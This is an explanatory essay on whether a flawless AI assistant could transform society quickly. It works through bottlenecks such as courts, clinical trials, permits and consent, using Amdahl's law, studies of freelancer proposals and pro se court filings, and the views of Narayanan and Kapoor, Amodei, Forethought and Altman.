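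Some objections to AI have nothing to do with how well it works. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren't using AI*, reports Gallup's finding that nearly half of the workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about privacy and security. Someone who thinks it wrong to replace human workers would have more reason to refuse an assistant if it did the work perfectly. Cost would also remain an obstacle unless someone else covered all of it.

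Habit would matter less if people didn't have to seek out the assistant. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which require no sign-up, while 49% said they used chatbots. A phone maker could put the assistant on the home screen, and many people would try it on the first day out of curiosity. But using it to solve a personal problem would probably take longer than reading a summary, and might require sharing passwords.

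An assistant that always worked would spread much faster than ChatGPT has. Even if it spread ten times as fast as ChatGPT did among American adults between 2024 and 2026, it would take about eleven months to go from 10% to 90% of them. To do that in a day, it would have to spread about 3,300 times as fast as ChatGPT did. Launching it on every phone could skip the slow early stage of adoption, but would do little to speed up the slow final stage, when the remaining people are those who don't want to give a company they don't trust access to their bank account.

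## Delays that remain when thinking is fast

Even if everyone in Ruth's city handed their problems to the assistant and it never made a mistake, Ruth would still have to wait for somebody to rule on her deposit. She would get her money sooner only to the extent that slow thinking had caused the old delay.

Suppose a claim like hers normally takes 90 days, with 3 days of drafting and 87 days of waiting for a tribunal, a simple kind of court that hears rent disputes. If the assistant drafts the claim instantly, the process takes 87 days, about 3% less.

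The same sum works for any process. Let s be the share of the elapsed time that gets faster. Even if that share shrinks to nothing, 1 − s of the original time is left, so:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

For Ruth's claim, the share of time spent thinking, s, is 3/90, so the whole process can run at most 1.03 times as fast. If thinking takes up 90% of a task, as it might when checking a long contract, the whole task can run up to ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs in which only part of the work can be split between processors.

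| Share of the time that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (the rent dispute) | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If 90% of a task is thinking and the rest is waiting, an AI that thinks ten times as fast completes the task 5.3 times as fast. More than half of the remaining time is then waiting, so even an infinitely fast AI couldn't quite double the speed again.

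The formula treats the waiting as fixed, but people can sometimes avoid it. If the landlord settles, Ruth doesn't need the tribunal and avoids the 87-day wait. Some of that wait may also be other people's thinking time, as clerks read files and judges write up earlier cases. If AI could do the work behind 60 of the 87 days, s would be 63/90 and Ruth's claim would take 27 days. People who disagree about how fast AI will change society mostly disagree about how much waiting is like those 60 days.

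### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the important delays will remain. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because invention, application, adoption and adaptation each have a speed limit. Narayanan's slides list some of these limits. Researchers tend to crowd around the same ideas. Products have to work reliably, which takes longer than getting them to work once. Users have to learn how to use them, and someone has to check that they are safe. Organisations, laws and norms then have to change. A more capable model directly helps with only some of these steps.

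They think AI will be adopted especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and for good reasons. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, compares chess with driving. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a car has to be tested on real roads, where mistakes can injure people and testing can't go faster than traffic.

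Hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without that proof. Epic, the hospital software company that made it, had found it accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Spending months testing the tool before relying on it would have delayed its adoption but made patients safer.

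In their September 2025 restatement in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are outside the systems themselves, and should be. An AI can't remove such limits just by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

They also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier technologies have already made most of the possible gains there. The term s in the formula is already small in many offices. A tribunal that moved from paper to email 20 years ago has less left for AI to speed up.

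Second Thoughts repeats the essay's point that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. If AI had done all of that work instantly, total working time would have fallen by 3.5% at most. Use has grown a lot since then, so the figures are less useful for judging AI's effects now than for showing how misleading a count of users can be.

Radiology is a better case because more time has passed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, since deep learning would obviously do better within five years. In his slides, Narayanan cites projections that radiology will grow for decades. He says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular thing, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

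Some critics think the word "normal" makes AI's impact sound smaller than it is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that reliability lags behind capability and that institutions change slowly, but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using these points to play down AI's impact. Slow change can still be enormous, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and say they expect profound effects. The objection is therefore mainly to their tone, and it gives little reason to expect those effects sooner.

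Their thesis is harder to defend if AI begins to improve itself. In the restatement they say that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the external bottlenecks. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain in *AI as Social Technology* that writers on AGI treat it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress. The criticism is fair for forecasts that never explain how a particular court or planning office would change, though some writers do try to explain this.

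### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electric motor. In a 19th-century factory, one steam engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and leather belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Around 1900, about two decades after Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power for American factory machinery.

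Many of the first factories to buy an electric motor put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the work went on much as before. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building and managers who knew how to lay it out, and owners of sound old mills had little reason to pull them down. Electric motors supplied more than half of factory power by about 1920, and factory productivity rose quickly over the next decade.

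The economic historian Paul David told this story in 1990, when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Sarma and colleagues cite him to show that a technology can transform an economy after decades without measurable gains. If AI hasn't yet raised productivity much, that is compatible with either a slow transformation or none.

AI has not obviously moved through the early stages faster than the computer did. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares several technologies by the dates of their breakthrough, first usable product and mass standard. The computer took ten years to get from the microprocessor (1971) to the IBM PC (1981), and AI took ten years to get from AlexNet (November 2012), the neural network that started the current wave, to ChatGPT (November 2022). Different milestones could give a different answer, but the paper also finds that firms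 adopt AI after their workers start using it, as they did with electricity and the PC.

Most offices, though, already have the computers and connections that AI needs, and the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) points out that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. AI could therefore avoid much of the delay that came from installing electricity, but it may still face the delay that came from rearranging the factory. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot may be like the mill with one big motor. Nobody yet knows what a law firm's equivalent of the single-storey factory would be, let alone a tribunal's.

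### Four industries that computers didn't fix

Some delays have little to do with how organisations use technology. In 2023 the economist Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, asked what AI would do for four large industries and found that intelligence was not what any of them most lacked:

- **Housing:** the main reason homes in big American cities cost so much is the rules on land use.
- **Energy:** anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a pipeline or a power line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits.
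- **Transport:** the government had opposed cutting even one person from freight-train crews, and English-speaking countries pay unusually high prices for urban railways.
- **Health:** the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, he thought, because of dysfunction in the industry.

He had once expected the internet to end the dominance of American estate agents, but they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. Computers, the internet and smartphones had not removed these bottlenecks, so he saw no reason to assume AI would.

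Media, which needs no building permits, was the one industry he was sure AI would disrupt. But media is only about 2% of world output. The bottleneck formula applies to costs as well as days, so if AI made every film, song and newspaper at no cost, the world would save about 2% of its output.

Dourado's argument is most convincing where somebody benefits from the delay. People who object to a new block of flats on their street usually understand the proposal well. A better explanation of why the city needs homes may not change their minds, and they can ask the assistant to write their objection.

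He is less certain than his conclusion sounds. In 1998 he watched a video over a dial-up modem at about one frame a second and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong, but says he would have been right to predict that online video wouldn't add much to economic growth.

That joke also shows the limits of his argument. People now spend hours a day watching online video, so it has changed ordinary life whatever it did for growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that better health from AI research could matter more for well-being than any effect on the size of the economy. If research gave Ruth several more decades of healthy life, she probably wouldn't care that productivity had grown slowly. But new treatments have to get through the trials that Dourado thinks are broken.

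### Could AI remove its own bottlenecks?

In all of these cases, people did the reorganising. A capable enough AI, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign a factory itself. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment.

AI might not need the organisation to change. Second Thoughts notes that earlier technologies forced people to restructure jobs around them, whereas AI could adapt to the job. A digital worker could fill in the tribunal's old forms, ring the clerk, and learn which judge wants photographs in colour. Firms take on new employees every week without reorganising, and most are useful within months. If AI joins an office as a new colleague does, the factory is a poor precedent for how long adoption will take.

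If reorganising a company turns out to be worthwhile, digital workers could do much of it. They could read all the company's procedures, draft better ones, move the records over and answer staff questions at any hour. A shortage of people who know how to reorganise would no longer slow the process.

An established company might still refuse to change, but new firms can bypass it. Suppose a start-up with ten employees and a lot of AI sells insurance that replaces rental deposits. If it is cheap enough, tenants will prefer flats that accept it. Landlords will then start accepting it, and disputes like Ruth's will stop reaching the tribunal, even if nobody reforms the tribunal itself. Firms that wait fall behind their competitors, and the same may be true of countries. Second Thoughts mentions places with little regulation, and companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws.

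*AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. But this is weak evidence that the firms using AI will soon reorganise, because investment doesn't by itself reorganise them.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that law, liability and customers' own caution will limit how far anyone can go. Uber got away with ignoring the rules partly because a passenger could see within minutes that the ride had worked. A start-up that ignored the rules on heart drugs would have a harder time, and its customers couldn't tell for years whether they had made a mistake. Competition also does little to speed up an institution that has no competitors. If Ruth's landlord refuses to settle, only a court can force him to pay, and she can't take her case to a faster one.

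### A century of progress in a decade

AI could also help with physical limits by inventing faster ways to do research and build things. Forethought argues that this would probably give the world a century of technological progress in ten years, even allowing for slow experiments.

Forethought's calculation starts from total research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year while people do nearly all of it. Because new ideas get harder to find and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way, Forethought estimates that making a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. It rounds this up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, which makes 10,000. In its cautious scenario, effort grows fivefold every year once AI matches human researchers. Over ten years that comes to growth of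 about ten million-fold, a thousand times what is needed.

With that much margin, Forethought could be wrong about many of its numbers and still reach the same conclusion. But the extra factor of ten assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments. If half the time in a field is spent on experiments that nobody can shorten, the field can move at most twice as fast, whether research effort grows ten-thousandfold or ten-millionfold.

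Forethought gives several reasons to think the need for experiments won't stop the acceleration. AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the rest. People would have strong reasons to run more experiments at once, and could later use robots to do them. Overall progress is also an average across fields, so the world could make a century's progress even if medicine made none, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough.

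That last point is a good answer about technology as a whole, but it won't help Ruth's headaches. Many of the problems people most want solved involve bodies, buildings or other people, and Forethought itself expects less of a speed-up in these areas.

Forethought also doesn't expect people to keep pace. Legislatures and courts have fixed schedules, and people can't think ten times as fast just because their tools improve. Forethought compares living through a decade of accelerated progress to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Technology could therefore advance much faster while the institutions that have to deal with it barely speed up.

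### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, is unusual in arguing for both very fast progress and hard limits on it. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in people believing AI will do a great deal of good. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what they could do in five to ten years.

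He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. In the same way, he says, we should ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs out first. He lists five things that could:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace
- data, which physicists, for example, can't get without bigger particle accelerators
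- predictability, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to forecast far ahead
- what people allow, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments
- the laws of physics

For these reasons he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, even though he is one of the best-known optimists about AI and assumes an AI far more capable than Ruth's assistant.

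But he thinks most of these limits will loosen. They would hold intelligence back a lot at first, but it would increasingly find ways around them. It might develop laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or help make clinical trials less bureaucratic.

Amodei's best evidence comes from the history of biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. No experiment had to run that long, so for most of that time the missing step was probably an idea. Amodei thinks about one such discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers.

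CRISPR may be a favorable example, since people remember the discoveries that look obvious afterwards. A treatment based on gene editing must also go through trials, which Amodei accepts can take years.

Some critics think Amodei's forecast is too fast, and others think it is too slow. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress because it gives more weight to human imperfections and legal constraints. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. Amodei had anticipated this objection in a footnote, where he says he expects AI to build better AI but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because each gain in intelligence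 helps less than the last.

His answer is right if the waits are fixed, but the commenter is right if a much smarter AI could get around waits that a merely brilliant one could not.

### Which waits more intelligence could shorten

The disagreement is about whether more intelligence can remove bottlenecks. If Ruth's city had a million brilliant, tireless advisers who had no legal powers and could not do physical work, some delays would soon disappear and others would hardly change.

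| Bottleneck | What the advisers could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | Drafting, predicting effects, finding compromises | Winning over or outvoting people who like the present law |
| Trials on human bodies | Design, recruitment, paperwork, analysis | Seeing what the treatment does to people |
| Construction | Design, scheduling, better machines | Making the first machines and moving materials |
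| Trust | Testing, monitoring, guarantees | Results that take years to appear |
| Consent | Explaining the choice, suggesting terms | The other person's decision |

A legislature can pass a law in a day if enough members want to. Dourado complains that it took a pandemic to get even modest use of remote medical appointments, but the pandemic also showed that rules and habits can change quickly under enough pressure. If an AI were visibly curing people in one country, neighboring governments could face a lot of pressure. Where voters are evenly split, though, the fight might last as long as it would without AI, because both sides would have brilliant advice from it.

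Trials on human bodies have a minimum length, but it is often much shorter than the time they take now. Suppose that testing a headache drug takes 6 months of planning, 12 months of recruiting, 6 months of treatment and 6 months of analysis. If AI eliminated the time spent on everything except treatment, the trial would take 6 months instead of 30, which is five times as fast. But if the trial had to test whether the drug is safe after ten years, the same savings would only shorten it from twelve years to ten.

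AI could still bring many more treatments in those ten years. It could run a hundred six-month trials at once, if enough people volunteered. None of them would finish sooner, but Ruth would be much more likely to find something that worked. AI might also discover an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the later harm. Researchers would have to check that sign against what happened to real patients, though records from old trials might already contain the data they need.

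Construction is likely to be slow at first and then perhaps very fast. The million advisers couldn't lay bricks, but they could design robots that do. Forethought expects robots eventually to build factories that make more robots, with output doubling every few years or even every few months. It expects a relatively gradual start because people would have to help build the first robots. Robots won't help much where permission takes longer than building. If a block of flats takes three years to approve and two to build, instant building would still leave a three-year wait.

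Intelligence can partly solve the problem of trust, because people don't always need to trust the AI itself. If a company promises to pay Ruth $1,200 whenever its assistant loses a deposit case it should have won, she only has to trust the company to pay. AI could help design and price such guarantees. They work less well for surgery, where money can't undo the mistake. A hospital that has had a sepsis tool fail may also want to see the next one work on its own patients before trusting it.

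Speeding up a slow process can also require going through that same process. A city that wants faster building permits has to change its planning law under the existing procedure, including the hearings. An AI might find the ideal reform in a morning, but the council might not vote on it for months.

The delay for consent differs from the others because removing all of it would mean acting without consent. The assistant can give Ruth's landlord a clear account of his chances and suggest a fair split, and he may agree in a minute instead of a month. But he may also want to sleep on it. Even if the assistant could predict perfectly that he would accept $700 on Thursday, moving the money on Monday would mean acting before he had agreed.

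## Whether solved personal problems add up to social change

Suppose the assistant gets past all those delays and has fixed a million people's problems by the evening. Premise 4 of the overnight argument is that society has then changed as much and as fast as those million lives. This is true only if each person's gain lasts once everyone else has the same help, and the gains that last change how people live.

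"Social change" here means a lasting shift in many people's behavior that an outsider could measure, such as how they spend their time, what work they do, whether they marry, where they move, how they vote, and how often they take disputes to court or see a doctor.

By this definition, an assistant could do a lot of good without changing society much. If everyone in Ruth's city lost their headaches tonight, many of them would have a better day tomorrow. But most would still get up at the usual time, go to the same job and come home to the same people. Fewer would call in sick, pharmacies would sell fewer painkillers, and an outsider might notice little else. Ending so much pain may well matter more than sick days or painkiller sales. But that is a claim that life would be better by the evening, which is easier to defend than the claim that society would be transformed.

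### What happens when everyone gets the fix

Personal fixes combine in at least four ways:

| How fixes combine | Example | One person gets the fix | Everyone gets the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | A headache | One person feels better | A million people feel better |
| They cancel out | A weak job application | The applicant is more likely to get the job | Everyone's chances are about the same as before |
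| They overload a shared service | A claim that was too hard to write | A judge soon hears the claim | Everyone waits in a long queue |
| They help others too | A contagious infection | The patient recovers and infects nobody | The infection may die out |

Premise 4 assumes that every problem is like the headache. This overstates the benefit of help with job applications, because a place on a shortlist is a positional good, meaning that its value depends on having more of it than others. If ten people apply for one job and all write better letters, nine still don't get it. The premise also understates the benefit of solving infections, because people who never used the assistant would stop catching them too.

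Ruth's deposit shows that one problem can behave in more than one of these ways. Thousands of claims like hers would overload the court, but if landlords then stopped keeping deposits on weak grounds, even tenants who never complained would be better off.

We can only guess how people's problems divide among the four rows. Many health problems probably belong in the first row. Competition for jobs, flats and school places mostly belongs in the second, and it often determines where people live and what work they do.

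### Better letters for the same jobs

Job applications are the best-measured case of personal fixes that cancel each other out. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. They compared jobs posted before and after ChatGPT's release, using a sample of about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

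Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal to a job post took some effort, and freelancers who made the effort were more likely to do the job well, so employers had a reason to prefer them. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job. A score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26.

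By mid-2024 that advantage had shrunk to about $15. The average proposal was longer and fitted the job better, although freelancers spent less time writing it. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the ones that fitted best had taken the least time. A high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would finish the job successfully.

The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Employers filled almost the same share of jobs as before, so each application's chance of winning the job fell to 45% of its old level. Each freelancer could now send more and better proposals, but the amount of available work did not grow.

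AI was not the only difference between the two periods compared. For example, more of the later applicants were newcomers who had never been hired on the site. The proposals were also short bids for work that usually takes hours or days. A cover letter for a permanent job may matter less to begin with, because the employer will interview the applicant anyway.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated what would happen if written proposals told employers nothing. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%. The researchers modeled the market before ChatGPT and inferred ability from freelancers' bids and effort. If the model is right, better letters for everyone would mostly change who gets the work and slightly hurt the market as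 a whole.

Websites could respond with fees that discourage mass applications. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect some to charge for actions that agents can do in bulk. At $2 per application, 5,000 applications sent overnight would cost the agent's owner $10,000. But even a small fee is hardest on someone who has been out of work for months.

Agents could also make the contest more useful by matching people to jobs better. Shahidi and colleagues point to a procedure from 1962 called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the jobs, and each employer ranks the applicants. Applicants apply to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants so far and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then try their next choice, and this continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no applicant and employer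 would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

Few job markets use this procedure, partly because nobody wants to rank a thousand jobs. An agent that knew its user well could do the ranking. That wouldn't create more jobs, but more people might end up in one that suited them, so the gains wouldn't entirely cancel out.

### A tribunal with too many good claims

Overload is easiest to see with an imaginary rent tribunal that can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 900. Then the assistant makes claims easy to draft, and the number received rises by half to 1,350. The backlog now grows by 350 claims a month. After a year, 4,200 claims are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four months.

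The trouble would start abruptly even if claims rose gradually. The tribunal's spare capacity could absorb an 11% increase, but beyond that the queue would grow every month.

The queue wouldn't grow forever, because long waits put people off. Suppose that each month of waiting discourages 50 people a month from filing. When the wait reaches seven months, 350 people a month are giving up, and the queue stops growing because new claims match the 1,000 a month that the tribunal decides. That is only 100 more than it decided before the assistant arrived, although 450 more people a month wanted to file. The people who give up may be those who most need their money soon.

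Many of the extra claims may come from tenants who had a valid case all along but couldn't face the forms. If the tribunal's staff could use AI to decide claims 35% faster and at least as well, all of those tenants would get a hearing and there would be no queue.

### More people in court without a lawyer

American federal courts may already be under this kind of pressure. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding prisoners' cases. People without a lawyer brought around 11% of these cases for about two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise, from 11.3% to 16.9%, in about 2.8 million filings. Both studies count filings in the same courts, so their agreement confirms the rise but provides little evidence about its cause.

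The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports 41,490 of these filings in fiscal 2025, nearly double the average before AI. Doubling a group that brought 11% of cases adds about 11% to the total, far less than the imaginary tribunal's 50%. But the tribunal had spare capacity, while the federal courts already had a backlog, and only Congress can add permanent judgeships to them.

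Each case also seems to generate more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which record everything filed or ordered in a case. By spring 2025, cases without lawyers were producing 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. If the number of cases roughly doubled, that is almost 30% more entries per case. The cases weren't finishing any faster. *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, an alert from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that federal judges have called the trend an "existential threat" to the judiciary but accept that AI could help more people get justice.

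According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, a 2018 study found that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. At that rate, a hundred extra cases would lead to about four extra wins. Shah and Levy found little sign that the newer cases were better or worse than the old ones. AI may have made it easy to write a complaint without changing the reasons such complaints fail.

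It is also uncertain how much of the rise AI caused. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before AI, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. They say they haven't identified a causal effect, because everyone got access to the new models at the same time, leaving no group without AI for comparison.

In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests that rising consumer debt and defaults may be another cause. He notes that filings by people without lawyers also rose around the Great Recession, by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. The recent rise is much larger, so debt alone probably can't explain it. But the recent growth includes consumer-credit and foreclosure cases, which rising debt would increase. Shah and Levy also found growth in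 civil rights cases, which fit the debt explanation less well, and almost none in patent or securities cases, where a well-written story doesn't help a plaintiff much.

Ruth's claim would go to a local court, where fees are lower and rules are simpler. Shah and Levy think the effect is probably larger there, but their data cover only federal courts.

Appeals and planning objections could produce the same overload. Suppose 40 people object to a block of flats and an official spends ten minutes on each objection, which adds up to less than a day's work. If assistants raise the number to 4,000, reading them takes 83 working days. The council could have an AI group the objections, and might find that they make the same five points. But 40 handwritten letters used to show that 40 people cared enough to write. As with the freelancers' proposals, the council would learn much less about how strongly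 anyone felt from 4,000 letters that took a minute each.

### Agents that bargain with each other

The contrary hope is that assistants would solve problems nobody can solve alone. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy and inexpensive, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that left both better off. Usually it isn't, because people have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Economists call the money, time and effort this takes "transaction costs". Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to cut these costs dramatically. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, says AI is already "collapsing" them.

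*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the most detailed account of what might follow. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. He imagines a delivery truck planning a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent announces a price for letting diesel fumes into the street, and the truck's agent decides whether to pay or go another way. If a woman in labour on the street needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices to let her through.

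The same approach could settle some disputes over building. Suppose a developer would gain $2 million from putting up flats that a hundred neighbours oppose. Ninety-nine of them would accept $10,000 each and one wants $40,000, for a total of $1.03 million, so a deal could leave everyone better off. Today the neighbours would probably fight the plan at public hearings, because nobody is going to negotiate a hundred separate contracts, but their agents could do so quickly.

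But faster negotiation doesn't remove people's reasons to hide what they would accept. If each neighbour gets the price they name, each has a reason to name a high one. Krier suggests that neighbours pool their demands into a single offer and all receive a common price, so that no one gains by exaggerating. However, if everyone has to agree, the common price must be at least $40,000, or $4 million in total, and the developer walks away from a deal that should have worked. Krier also suggests taxing people on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but would also tax the neighbour who really does care that much.

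Even when bargaining is easy, the law has to establish who pays whom. If the family has a right to clean air, the truck's owner pays them, but if the owner has a right to use the road, the family pays to keep the truck away. Residents of a poor street might also accept trucks for a sum that residents of a rich street would refuse. Krier answers that thousands of poor residents could bargain together in an instant, and that communities could settle some questions by equal votes instead of money. But somebody still has to decide which questions go to a vote, and people may disagree about that as fiercely as they do about the flats.

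Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious about the overall effect. They note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search so easy, and it mostly didn't. Agents may also bargain for longer than people do, since they lose little by waiting. Ruth's agent and her next landlord's agent might start negotiating over a summer flat a year and a half in advance.

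If agents learned to settle shared problems, premise 4 would understate what the assistant could do, because each person's assistant would become more useful as more of their neighbours got one. This is still conjecture, and most of it depends on new rules about rights, votes and taxes, which people would have to agree on before the agents could apply them.

### Large changes that feel ordinary

A transformed society might also not feel transformed to the people living in it. Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, argues this in *The Gentle Singularity*, whose title refers to a point at which technological progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. He thinks that the takeoff has already begun and that living through it will be manageable, because people quickly get used to each new ability. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon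 they ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

He adds that exponential growth always looks steep ahead and flat behind. Something that doubles every year is always about a thousand times larger than it was ten years earlier and will grow about a thousandfold again in the next ten, so no single year stands out as the one in which everything changed.

That is right about the shape of the curve, but a smooth curve can still rise too fast for people to keep up.

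A change can be large even if people get used to it. Suppose the share of adults who eat dinner with someone else falls from 60% to 40% over ten years. Hardly anyone would notice a drop of two percentage points a year at their own table, but over the decade it would be a large change in how people live. This is one reason to define social change by counts of what people do instead of by how surprised they feel.

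Altman is hardly a disinterested observer, as Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* notes, because he has a commercial interest in people feeling calm about AI. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* makes the stronger objection that Altman's essay tries to convince readers everything will be fine when by default it won't be. Altman does say that making AI reliably do what people want comes first, so his gentle singularity depends on solving a problem he admits is still open.

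Even if he is right, his predictions give little support to the overnight argument. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he doubts that society will adopt a new social contract all at once. He expects gradual changes that will look big a few decades later. He also thinks that in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

### Change that comes before the assistant

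Society could also change before anyone has the assistant. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a break in how society behaves caused by people expecting the technology to arrive. He compares it to a bank run. If enough customers believe the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound before.

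Something similar could happen in Ruth's city. If landlords heard that every tenant would have a perfect advocate by next spring, some might replace deposits with higher rents this winter. Students might drop out of law school. If the assistant then turned out not to work, rents would still be higher and the city might be short of lawyers. These are guesses, but people could react in these ways even if the assistant never existed.

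Jedlička is more concerned with conflict. He imagines one group whose income depends on AI and another that has lost jobs or independence because of it, each organising against the other. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded protection from AI in 2023. A strong enough reaction could slow or stop AI development, so predicting a singularity could help prevent one.

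Conflict of this kind can break out suddenly even when opinions change slowly. In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person joins a protest once enough others have joined. Suppose that in a group of a hundred people, one will protest alone, one will join when there is 1 protester, one when there are 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all hundred are protesting. Now suppose the second person would wait for 2 protesters instead of 1. Nobody follows the first person, who protests alone. The two groups have almost identical opinions, so a survey might not have detected the difference.

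The same model fits landlords who will drop deposits once enough of their competitors have. Many small individual changes can therefore produce an abrupt social one, as premise 4 requires, but the timing depends on how people's thresholds are distributed.

Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely a social singularity is, and he says its timing is hard to predict. He uses his historical cases as illustrations. The idea is also hard to test, because almost any large political reaction to AI could count as a social singularity afterwards. But he gives a reason to doubt the order of events in the overnight argument, which puts social change last. Fear of the assistant could change a society before any of its personal problems were solved.

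### Free time and fewer favours

If the assistant did solve people's personal problems, they would have time and attention to spare, and how they used that time and attention might matter more for social change than the solutions themselves. What follows is conjecture.

Suppose the assistant saves each adult two hours of errands a week. In a city with a million adults, that adds up to two million hours, the weekly work of 50,000 full-time employees. But each person gains only about 17 minutes a day, and few would change jobs or join a political party because of it. Someone who spends 15 hours a week on paperwork for a disabled parent, however, could perhaps take a job if they got those hours back. The largest changes would therefore probably come among people whose problems had been taking up much of their time.

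People might also spend some of the time they save on meeting higher standards. Washing machines made each load of laundry much easier, and people began washing their clothes more often. With an assistant to do the work, Ruth might compare forty flats before moving instead of four, and then have to read about all the ones it recommended.

The attention that people regain when a personal problem is solved is hard to measure. Someone who stops worrying about debt may sleep better, have more patience with their children and start thinking about the next election, or they may find something else to worry about. Altman expects people to find new things to want, and if he is right, they will always have personal problems.

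The most important effect might be that people need each other less. People often get to know each other through a favour, such as borrowing a ladder or asking a colleague how to deal with a landlord. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks met more people in person. The effect was small, but an assistant that could handle every problem would replace many more requests for help.

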